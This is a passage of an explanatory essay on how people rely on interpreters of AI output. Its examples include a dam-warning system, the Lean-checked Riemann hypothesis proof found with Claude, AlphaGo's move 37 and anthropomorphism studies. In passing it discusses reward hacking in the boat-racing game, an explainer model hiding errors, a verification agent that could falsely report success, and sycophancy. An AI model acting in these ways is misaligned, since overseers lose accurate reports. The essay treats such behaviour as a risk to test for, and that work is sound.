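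or about 98.8%. But they disagree about nearly one message in five. If a third interpreter of the same quality settles those, the majority is right 97.2% of the time overall.

The gain depends on the interpreters making their mistakes independently. Suppose each is still wrong 10% of the time, but they learned from the same teacher and share a misconception that misleads them both on 8% of messages. Each also makes a mistake alone on another 2%. They now agree on 96% of messages and are both right on 88%, so when they agree, they are right about 91.7% of the time (88 ÷ 96). That is barely better than the 90% from asking only one of them. They would also seem more reliable than the independent pair, because they would disagree much less often.

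AI intermediaries are likely to make the same mistakes as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An operator who asks three leading chatbots what a message means may therefore learn little more than they would from asking one.

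Shared interests can be worse. If both interpreters work for the dam's owner, who doesn't want to pay for flooded fields, they may both read every warning as advice to keep watching the gauges. The operators would then learn nothing from the interpreters' agreement.

### Testing an explanatory model

The intermediary could be a model built specifically to explain another model. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, include a separate explanatory model among five design patterns for AI systems that people can learn from. They point out that evidence may support an explanation that its readers don't understand, and that readers may be satisfied with a false one. The operators at the dam would also need to know whether the explanation describes the system they actually have.

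The owner could test the explanation by using it to make predictions. Suppose that, according to the explanatory model, the system orders the gates open whenever pressure at gauge 17 rises for more than a week while the lake stays level. Engineers invent 200 sets of readings, use this account to predict the system's advice for each, and then run the system. If the predictions match the advice 180 times, the account is 90% faithful on those cases. The cases need to be hard ones, because if the system would advise keeping the gates shut in 190 of them, an account that said only "it always keeps them shut" would score 95%.

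The engineers should compare the explanatory model's account with what the system advises, even where the advice is wrong. A model that corrected the system's mistakes without reporting them might give better advice, but the operators would think their system was safer than it was.

An account can predict well and still give the wrong reason. Gauges 14 and 17 usually rise together, so an account based on gauge 17 would predict well even if the system was using gauge 14. The engineers could check which gauge the system uses by giving it readings in which only one rises.

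They could also plant a hint, like the one about the Stanford professor, and count how often the explanation mentions the hint when the hint changes the system's advice. Developers could test summaries of a chain of thought by inserting a plan to cheat into the raw text and counting how often the summary mentions it. A model that describes its own computations should have to pass the same tests.

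The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to this approach in 2019. She argued that an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, while one that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. For important decisions, she recommended models simple enough for people to read, which she argued are often just as accurate. If a readable model predicted dam failures as well as the system does, the owner should buy it, but the engineers' failure to notice anything by Tuesday suggests that nobody has one.

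### A proof with no paper

In November 2026, mathematicians had to rely on nearly every kind of intermediary. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, and it came with a four-page note but no paper.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the estimate is only about 129 too high. Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to the zeta function. For s greater than 1, it is the sum

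ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, so that they all lie on one vertical line.

A reading aid, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), reduces the argument to three steps. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums over the limit, so there can't be one there. Since the zeros in question come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, there can't be one to the left either. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the limit.

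For large parts of the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Levent Alpöge was more a spokesperson for Claude than an interpreter, because he couldn't yet fully explain them. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026).

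### What Lean checked and what people had to read

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, works the same way no matter who wrote the proof. But code can compile without proving the theorem named in its title. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates this with the theorem that 2 equals 2. If a programmer types the word "sorry" where the proof should go, Lean marks the goal as finished even though nobody has proved anything. Code can also introduce a new axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof.

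Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published advice on AI-written proofs in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He mentioned that Lean's kernel had already had one bug that undermined its results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Buzzard's four questions: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

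Only people can answer the question about meaning. Some of their work was already done here, because the hypothesis was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe their work on it there in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German explainer, notes that Alpöge couldn't tailor the statement to suit his proof because it was already in the library.

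In words, Mathlib's version is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even whole number, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to see what goes wrong. Without the condition about even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 isn't ½.

The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give it about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis left out the condition about 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that a value of 0 there would make the formal hypothesis false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value isn't 0, so the condition turned out to be harmless and unnecessary.

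Alpöge's release also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19. Mathlib had no statement of this hypothesis, so people had to read the one in the release. In two of its lines, writing ≤ instead of < would have included the zeros that have a real part of 0 and made the claim false. Altogether, to know what the 17 million lines proved, a person had to read about twenty lines and trust or inspect the definitions behind them.

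Machines could do the rest of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents the checks Sutherland ran at MIT, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes others at the University of Waterloo. On 21 November, Lean's developers and Mathlib's maintainers backed a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which expresses "full confidence".

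| Check | What it guards against | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Errors in the code | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others |
| List the axioms behind each theorem | Hidden assumptions and "sorry" | Sutherland and Rubinstein |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis | Sutherland and the Lean and Mathlib communities |
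| Run other kernels on the proof | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean and Mathlib communities |

The other kernels matter because a false proof is less likely to get past several kernels than one. One of them, nanoda, is written in a different programming language from Lean's own kernel and accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. But programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written independently, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two of the kernels that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, provide stronger evidence because each comes with its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

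The checks may also have involved a shared interest, because Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran them with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model had found the proof. An agent biased toward accepting the proof could in principle have reported a success that never happened. But a false report would have been very easy to expose. Dozens of people built the code and got the same exported file, which Sutherland published with his logs, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes.

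The communities announced their confidence before some slow checks had finished. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's own kernel had accepted every file separately but hadn't finished checking the proof as a whole. The unfinished check soon mattered much less, because within a few days mathematicians had a second proof to check.

### Making the proof readable

Alpöge's note explained the missing paper by falsely saying that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published in Futurism on 28 November, Landymore (2026) reported that Alpöge had since called the figure a joke. Landymore gave the real length as 60,000 pages. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, also reports that the figure was a joke and that Alpöge apologised.

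By then the number had spread widely. Maier and Torres both repeated it, and on 26 November Jay (2026) was still using it in a Chinese report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, to estimate that a shorter version of the proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. A reader who compared the three articles would have found that they agreed, but all three had relied on the same note. A Lean check couldn't have caught the error either, because the length of an unpublished paper isn't part of the theorem.

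Rubinstein began to translate the proof almost at once. His guide, written with Claude and two rival AI systems, Codex and Gemini, grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It covers only the original hypothesis and puts the argument in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis mainly from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, along with two more technical estimates. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

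The guide therefore outlines the proof but leaves thirteen places to fill in, and Rubinstein labels it a work in progress. Lean's certificate doesn't cover the guide's prose, which could come to differ from the code, as the written Navier–Stokes proof did. The reading aid with the three steps partly addresses this problem. Its makers isolated the step from the limit on sums over primes to the Riemann hypothesis, and had Lean's kernel check it with the limit as an explicit assumption. This is a good way to test an explanation of a proof, because a wrong account of how the parts fit together would probably fail the check.

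Other volunteers tried to shrink the code. Jay reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it and that the rest builds the tools the argument needs, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. When the volunteers deleted everything the final theorem didn't use, they removed at most 8% of the code, and the remainder didn't compile.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original. It takes an hour or two to build on an ordinary 12-core machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Rubinstein's group finished checking the rewrite the next day. Six kernels accepted it, and its five theorems matched the required statements. The hypothesis would therefore still have a proof even if somebody found a fault in the original 17 million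 lines.

The rewrite shows that much of the original's length came from how Claude wrote it, not from the mathematics. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) argues that shorter proofs are generally easier to understand, provided they can draw on concepts readers already know. That seems right for the reduction from 17 million lines. But Sernau also released an edition for people to read, with explanatory notes and a guide to its parts, and it has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. Past a certain point, shortening a text saves the machine work but makes the text harder to read, as happened when the agents wrote "@D8fB".

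Readers can also ask a model for this kind of help themselves. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) passes on the complaint that even experts struggled with the mathematics papers OpenAI had released in bulk in October. Someone asked Claude to rewrite one and got a better-written version. But a fluent rewrite can hide a mistake. Buzzard's post mentions that three of those papers, none of which came with Lean code, have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. A model that changed the sign without telling readers would have misled them about the original, even if the new version was correct.

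### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians quickly became very sure of a theorem that they couldn't explain. Maier reports that Sutherland put the chance of anything fishy at "approximately zero". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

This reverses an older problem, in which referees understood a proof's strategy but couldn't check all the calculations. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a partly computer-based proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, a panel of referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team completed a formal proof in 2014.

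An even closer comparison came on the day of Alpöge's release, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The proof Alpöge released was correct but illegible. People could read Masullo's draft, but its human readers had missed faults in it for months. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within about eight hours.

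For many purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can now drop the "if" without knowing how the proof works, but they can't yet use its ideas on other problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years. Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which ends when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

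There is considerable demand for that. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

A checker like Lean can settle a claim only if someone can state it completely in formal terms. Such claims include theorems, as well as claims that a program never divides by zero, that a circuit adds correctly or that a timetable has no clashes.

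Lean couldn't check most of the dam system's advice. It could check a calculation showing that if the soil lets water through at a certain rate and the lake falls by three metres, the pressure in the equations drops below the design limit. As with Sahai's fusion plant, a proof couldn't show that the real soil behaves that way, that gauge 17 is working or that it will rain on Saturday. It also couldn't establish how small a risk of disaster would justify flooding a campsite. A technician can test the gauge, an inspector can look for muddy water below the dam, and anyone can look up the forecasters' record. If the system labelled its whole message "verified" because Lean had approved the calculation, the operators would be right to ask which sentences the label covered.

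### The power of interpreters

People who can't read the original or test the claim depend on whoever can. The priests who kept the Sibylline Books used that position in 56 BC, when Roman politicians were competing to lead an army to Egypt and restore its exiled king, Ptolemy XII. The priests announced that they had found a verse warning the Romans not to help the king with a large force, and nobody else could check whether it had already been in the books. A tribune made them read it out in public before the Senate had agreed, and the plan to send an army collapsed. Cicero wrote to one of the competitors that the senators had accepted the religious objection out of ill will and disgust at the king's bribes, not out of piety.

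The board's power came from choosing which verse to report, when to report it and what to say it meant. An AI company that shows only summaries can make the same choices. In the Riemann case, Anthropic made the model, employed the man who announced the proof and produced the edition that people can read. The announcement also came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge denied that this was the reason for the timing. Mathematicians don't need to trust Anthropic about the theorem, because they have the code. They depend on Anthropic somewhat more for the explanation, so it helps that Rubinstein works elsewhere and also used rival models.

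Interpreters can also have less power than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. The engineer who signs "We have reviewed the analysis and agree" after an hour with the data is in that position. If the operators flood the campsite for nothing, an inquiry will question her, not the system. This gives her a reason to weaken "must" to "favours" even if she has understood the message perfectly.

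One remedy is to use rival interpreters, which works best when their interests conflict. The campsite's owner loses money if the gates open, and the village below loses far more if the dam fails. If each hires an engineer and both engineers read the message as an order to open the gates by noon on Friday, their agreement is much stronger evidence than the same reading from two of the dam owner's employees. The engineers should read the message separately and, if they use AI models to help, use different ones.

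The owner should also publish the original message beside every summary, so that rival interpreters can use it to challenge each other's summaries. Most people will never read the original, but an interpreter who knows that someone might check is likely to take more care. If the message contains the code for the inspection hatch, the owner can black out the code and say that it has been removed.

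Published originals also help people check false criticism. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes how many people amplified a supposed debunking of the Riemann proof. Someone who can't read Lean can't judge such a claim directly, but can ask which line of the proof the kernels should have rejected and pay a programmer to rerun the kernels.

The operators should also be able to question the system directly. They could show it the engineer's report and ask what she had left out or changed. Since a model may agree with whatever its users suggest, they would do better to begin with a question that doesn't contain the answer. If they ask "Is before the weekend all right?", the system might say yes even if the gates have to be open sooner. If they ask "When do the gates have to be open?" and it replies "By noon on Friday", they will know that the report gave a later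 deadline than the system did.

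## What makes an AI seem alien

If the operators ask the dam system when the gates have to be open, it replies, "By noon on Friday." An engineer would have said the same, so even if a very alien mind produced that answer, nobody would suspect it from the words.

An AI can seem alien because of its manner, its content or its conduct. Its manner is strange when it uses odd wording, stays silent or keeps its distance, as in the riddle about the left foot. Its content is strange when it includes an idea that no person had, such as the pattern of readings the system found on 22 earlier occasions. Its conduct is strange when it wants or prioritizes something that people wouldn't. Suppose there are two safe ways to lower the lake, one that floods an empty field and one that floods the campsite's office. If the system recommends flooding the office because there is a gauge in the field, its conduct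 is strange even though its English is clear.

A strange way of communicating quickly becomes familiar. If an AI sent a dam's operators riddles every week, they would soon learn that "the left foot" meant the left end of the dam, much as an outsider can learn agents' private shorthand. A strange manner is also weak evidence about the mind behind it, since a crashed computer can be silent too, and obscure remarks can seem profound even when the speaker is shallow (the guru effect).

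### Move 37

The best-known case of strange content comes from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players traditionally learned that such a move gives away too much, because the opponent can take solid territory along the fourth line beneath it. One professional commentator at first thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and lost the game. AlphaGo estimated from human games that a person would have played the move about one time in 10,000.

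AlphaGo's move arrived in the ordinary way. Aja Huang put a stone on the board, as he had done 18 times already in that game. AlphaGo gave no riddle or explanation, and spectators who didn't play Go had to learn from the commentators that the move was unusual.

Move 37 seemed less strange as players studied it, and teachers now explain it to students. AlphaGo had judged the position differently from the professionals, but in a way people could learn from. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and reported in 2023 that, after programs like AlphaGo appeared, people played better and tried new moves more often.

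Humans can play strange moves too, and a strange move can be a mistake. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance. AlphaGo then made several bizarre moves. Viewers who remembered move 37 had reason to wonder whether these were brilliant too, since they couldn't tell from how odd a move looked whether it was good. The moves were bad, and Lee won.

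Researchers later found a deeper difference between people and Go programs, but only because they went looking for it. In 2023, an amateur called Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human, in 14 games out of 15. Following a plan that another program had discovered, he built a large loop around a group of KataGo's stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere. A human player would have noticed the loop. KataGo could not recognize such loops, a weakness nobody had suspected through the millions of superb games it had played.

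### Where novelists put the strangeness

Writers need an alien mind to be strange but still have a reason to deal with people. In Centauri Dreams' *Writing a Social Insect Civilization* (2025), a novelist describes designing the aliens before the plot, then finding them so alien that they had no reason to talk to humans. More often, writers make aliens too human. Khan's *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the poet Jackie Wang, who was disappointed that the aliens at a UFO museum in Roswell all had two legs, two eyes and a mouth.

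Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) makes an AI seem alien by having it say strange things in an ordinary manner. The American military builds Golem to plan wars, but it loses interest in them and lectures to scientists instead. In fluent, sarcastic human language, it tells its audience that evolution uses them as carriers for a genetic code that matters more than they do. It also explains that it has to narrow itself to talk to them at all. Then it stops speaking, which is impressive only because the lectures came first. The people left behind can't tell whether it has moved on to something better or broken down.

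In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI Wintermute talks to a hacker called Case by taking on the faces of people he knows, including a dealer and a man who trades in stolen goods. It tells Case that it needs these masks to talk to him. Its manner is strange in one famous scene, where a row of payphones rings one at a time as Case walks past. But in the rest of the book, Wintermute is unsettling because it arranges people's lives, and some of their deaths, so that it can merge with another AI.

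The Machine in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) watches everyone in America and predicts violent crimes, but it gives the heroes only a person's social security number. The number identifies one person among about 330 million, which takes roughly 28 bits of information. It doesn't show whether that person is the victim or the killer, which would take one more bit, and most episodes are about finding that out. The Machine seems remote and oracular because its inventor restricted it to numbers so that nobody could use it to spy on people. In later seasons it speaks through a woman called Root, who hears it through an implant, and it comes to seem less like an oracle and more like a friend.

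Peter Watts uses several intermediaries in *Blindsight* (2006). The narrator, Siri Keeton, has the job of explaining the work of enhanced minds to people who couldn't follow it, and he believes he can do this without understanding it himself. The ship's AI has been speaking through the crew's commander, though they think the orders are his own. The most alien speaker in the book, a vast object called Rorschach, hails the crew directly in chatty, idiomatic English that it has picked up from human radio traffic. Its fluency becomes frightening as the ship's linguist gradually concludes that it doesn't understand a word.

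Ted Chiang's very short story "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000) is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, in a future where "metahumans", people with enhanced minds, have taken over research. Ordinary scientists spend their careers translating metahuman papers and taking metahuman inventions apart. The editorial is calm and well written and contains no alien speech. The metahumans seem distant because ordinary humans can no longer do the work. In another short story, Uncanny Magazine's *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know*, an old AI writes advice that people can read. Newer AIs mostly agree that the advice is helpful, but few humans can understand their reasons.

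### Strange speech or strange priorities

In most of these works, the odd manner adds little to the effect or has a human explanation. Several contributors to *Writing a Super Intelligent AI* give similar advice. One says the interesting question about such a character is what it wants. Another recommends Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, whose AIs run enormous spaceships and chat like witty people, and Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where readers learn about a hostile superintelligence mainly from its actions.

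Odd speech also tends to make a character look less intelligent. The android Data in *Star Trek* sounds non-human because he doesn't understand jokes. A contributor who works in AI calls this unscientific, since joking is a common human pattern and a mind as fast as Data's should have learned it. If Data can't imitate a laugh as well as a child can, viewers are mistaking a gap in his abilities for depth.

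Strange priorities can also stop seeming alien once they are well explained. In an example from the same thread, someone standing outside a supermarket asks an AI to buy milk, and it turns round, crosses the street and comes back from a small shop with a bottle. This looks eerie until the reader learns that the AI had checked a database and found that the supermarket had run out. A person with the same information would have crossed the street too. The contributor tries to keep the strangeness by adding that the AI wouldn't understand why anyone asked, but a capable AI could easily work that out.

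A writer who wants mystery has to withhold some of the explanation, and so would a developer who wanted an AI to keep its mystique. But the milk errand stops seeming strange once it is explained because the aim behind it was familiar all along. If the dam system explains its advice about the campsite office by saying that the gauge in the field is the only one that would warn the village of a collapse, most people would agree with it. If it says instead that it values accurate readings more than buildings, even when nobody uses the readings, the operators would understand it perfectly and be more alarmed than before.

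In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points, which players collect by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored on average about 20% higher than human players. The reward fully explains this behavior, but understanding it doesn't change the fact that the program was trained to score points rather than to win the race.

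Conduct is therefore the best of the three guides to a real difference, and that difference can remain even after people are used to the system and have heard a full explanation. Conduct is also the hardest to observe, because a system with unusual priorities may act like everyone else until those priorities affect a decision. The operators would learn more by giving the system a hundred invented choices between gauges, buildings and fields than by studying its prose.

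### What people notice in real chatbots

People mostly judge how human a chatbot seems by how it converses. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Asked afterwards what had made it seem human or not, about 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 22% how fast it replied. A developer could easily change the reply speed without changing the model. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree when asked about it in a questionnaire.

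A second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, compared two versions of the chatbot. One had a robot emoji and a factual tone. The other had a human name, varied its speed, used slang, and was warm and curious about the user. People rated the second version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. They wrote more to it, but in a game where they could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points, they gave both versions about the same amount.

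Some countries differed from the average. Brazilian participants said they trusted the most humanlike version more, while Japanese participants said they trusted the chatbot less when it had the human name and slang without the warmth. These results are only suggestive, because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The participants also talked with the chatbot about food, which gave them little reason to think about trust.

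How human an AI seems appears to depend more on its warmth than on its competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 58 people, mostly students, talk to a chatbot instructed to show different levels of warmth and competence. On seven-point scales, going from the least to the most warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no clear effect on human-likeness. A cold, capable system could therefore seem quite inhuman and still win people's trust, which is roughly how audiences respond to Golem.

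Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, as summarised in a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). These are correlations, so good advice may have persuaded people that ChatGPT was intelligent.

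Single words matter less than critics of chatbots often assume. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding a voice to the text made it seem more human. According to Freire and colleagues, the pronoun made no overall difference to how human it seemed, and had small and inconsistent effects on how accurate or risky its answers seemed. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested chatbots with eight verbal personalities. Personality affected how competent they seemed, but overall differences in trust were too small to rule out chance. Pessimistic chatbots scored slightly lower on trust than optimistic ones.

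Describing AI in human terms may also affect people's views less than is feared. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version had the phrase "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace teachers and doctors. The final sample had 815 people.

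Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if the wording mattered and if it didn't. On 12 of the 13 measures, the results favoured little or no effect, and the other was inconclusive. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks, and their opinion of AI's effect on society fell. Those results were about 147,000 times as probable if the articles had changed their minds as if they hadn't. So the content of one reading session can change people's views, but the humanising words had little or no measurable effect. Years of exposure to such words might still have one. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, 2024) had found much the same with 954 people, who were no more likely to trust invented products described in human terms.

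None of these experiments compared how alien a source seemed when it gave people the same advice as a riddle, as a plain message and through an interpreter. Hou and colleagues didn't test an AI's own speech. The comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take forecasts from a strong system and a weak one and deliver each in all three ways. If people found the riddles equally alien whichever system made the forecasts, the impression would come from the wording alone. The researchers should also ask people what they thought the advice meant, and repeat the test after a month, when the novelty had worn off.

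### How human should an AI sound?

The case for making AI sound less human starts with people's right to know what they are talking to. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* proposes that every talking AI use a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks their voices in *Doctor Who*. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. If part of the voice is at 200 hertz and the tone is at 30, the result contains 170 and 230 hertz, a combination no human voice produces. Listeners can still understand the words and can recognise the effect within a second in any language. Scammers wouldn't use it, as the article acknowledges, but most AI voices come from a few large companies that could.

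Another complaint is that a human manner hides who is responsible. FlowingData quotes a *New York Times* report in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to ChatGPT's "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He would prefer a statement that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to answer such requests. Whether or not a chatbot should call itself "I", that wording is better because it tells users who made the decision and whom they could complain to.

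Companies have a commercial reason to keep chatbots humanlike. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in Hindi's *Robert: Humanlike chatbots are good for business, but risky for users* (2025), calls users' dependence on chatbots problematic but good for business. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) adds that the behaviours some users may value most, such as sympathy and emotional understanding, may also carry the greatest ethical risks.

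Removing the human manner from text is technically easy. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 seven rules, which forbade things like the first person, apologies, greetings and hedges such as "it seems". The model then used 33 humanlike expressions in 390 conversations about programming, compared with 1,233 in as many conversations without the rules. Its answers were also about half as long. Miller didn't measure whether they were as good, or whether programmers checked them more carefully.

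Some of the rules would help at the dam. Miller points out that "I've fixed the bug" suggests that somebody has checked the fix, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the reader to check. But another rule requires the model to list trade-offs instead of using phrases like "It would be better to". A dam system that followed that rule might describe what happens with the gates open and with the gates shut without ever telling the operators which it recommends.

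A mechanical tone can also mislead people. Miller's instructions to the model describe it as having no preferences or intentions. That is at best a simplification, since Claude's preferences showed even in the coin-toss experiment, where it was writing the user's lines. People expect a tool that talks like a compiler to have no aims of its own, and a system that did have aims would benefit from that expectation.

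A more radical proposal is to make AIs seem very alien on purpose. The essay *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models* argues that if people felt how different AI is, they would take its risks more seriously, and that this might improve regulation. The worry about complacency is reasonable, but an alien manner added by a designer is as artificial as a friendly one, and it could teach people that dangerous AIs sound weird and polite ones are safe. Watching an amateur beat the Go program KataGo by trapping its stones in a loop would show them better how a machine can differ from a person.

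Xiao and Ng (2025) defend humanlike cues as a deliberate design strategy. They argue that these cues let people talk to a system in familiar terms and use it with less effort, which matters when operators face a tight deadline. Freire and colleagues are much more worried about humanlike design, but they don't recommend removing all of it. They favour matching it to the setting, and cite research by Pavone and colleagues that recommends combining a friendly tone and simple avatar with openness about what the system is. They also warn that people may keep treating a chatbot as a person after being told that it isn't one.

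Users' own preferences point both ways. Of the people in the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% wanted future AIs to be more humanlike. But Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found that people choosing between actual replies tended to prefer the less humanlike one. They scored the tone of each reply with an older language model, GPT-2:

score = log [P(reply after "He said" or "She said") ÷ P(reply after "It said")]

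One measure scores text above zero if people are more likely to say it than things are. "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below. The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples. Participants in their user study complained that phrases like "happy to help" added words without information, and that "I can imagine that feeling" was misleading. These complaints may be compatible with wanting an AI to follow a conversation as well as a friend does, since that doesn't require it to pretend to have human experiences.

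The case for a familiar voice is stronger when it comes to the content of a message, because the experiments give little reason to think that an odder one would make people more careful. In the study by Kadambi and colleagues, apparent competence affected trust far more than warmth did, and a robotic voice doesn't make a system seem less competent. People need plain statements of how the AI differs from a person at the points where they would otherwise assume too much. The dam operators already know that their system is an AI, so they would learn nothing from a general reminder. A statement such as "I have not checked whether anyone is at the campsite" is useful because they would assume that a colleague had checked.

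The case for a robotic sound is much stronger when people don't know what is speaking. If the system phones the night shift with its voice run through a ring modulator, whoever answers would hear that the caller isn't a human engineer, and the system could still ask them in ordinary English to open the gates.
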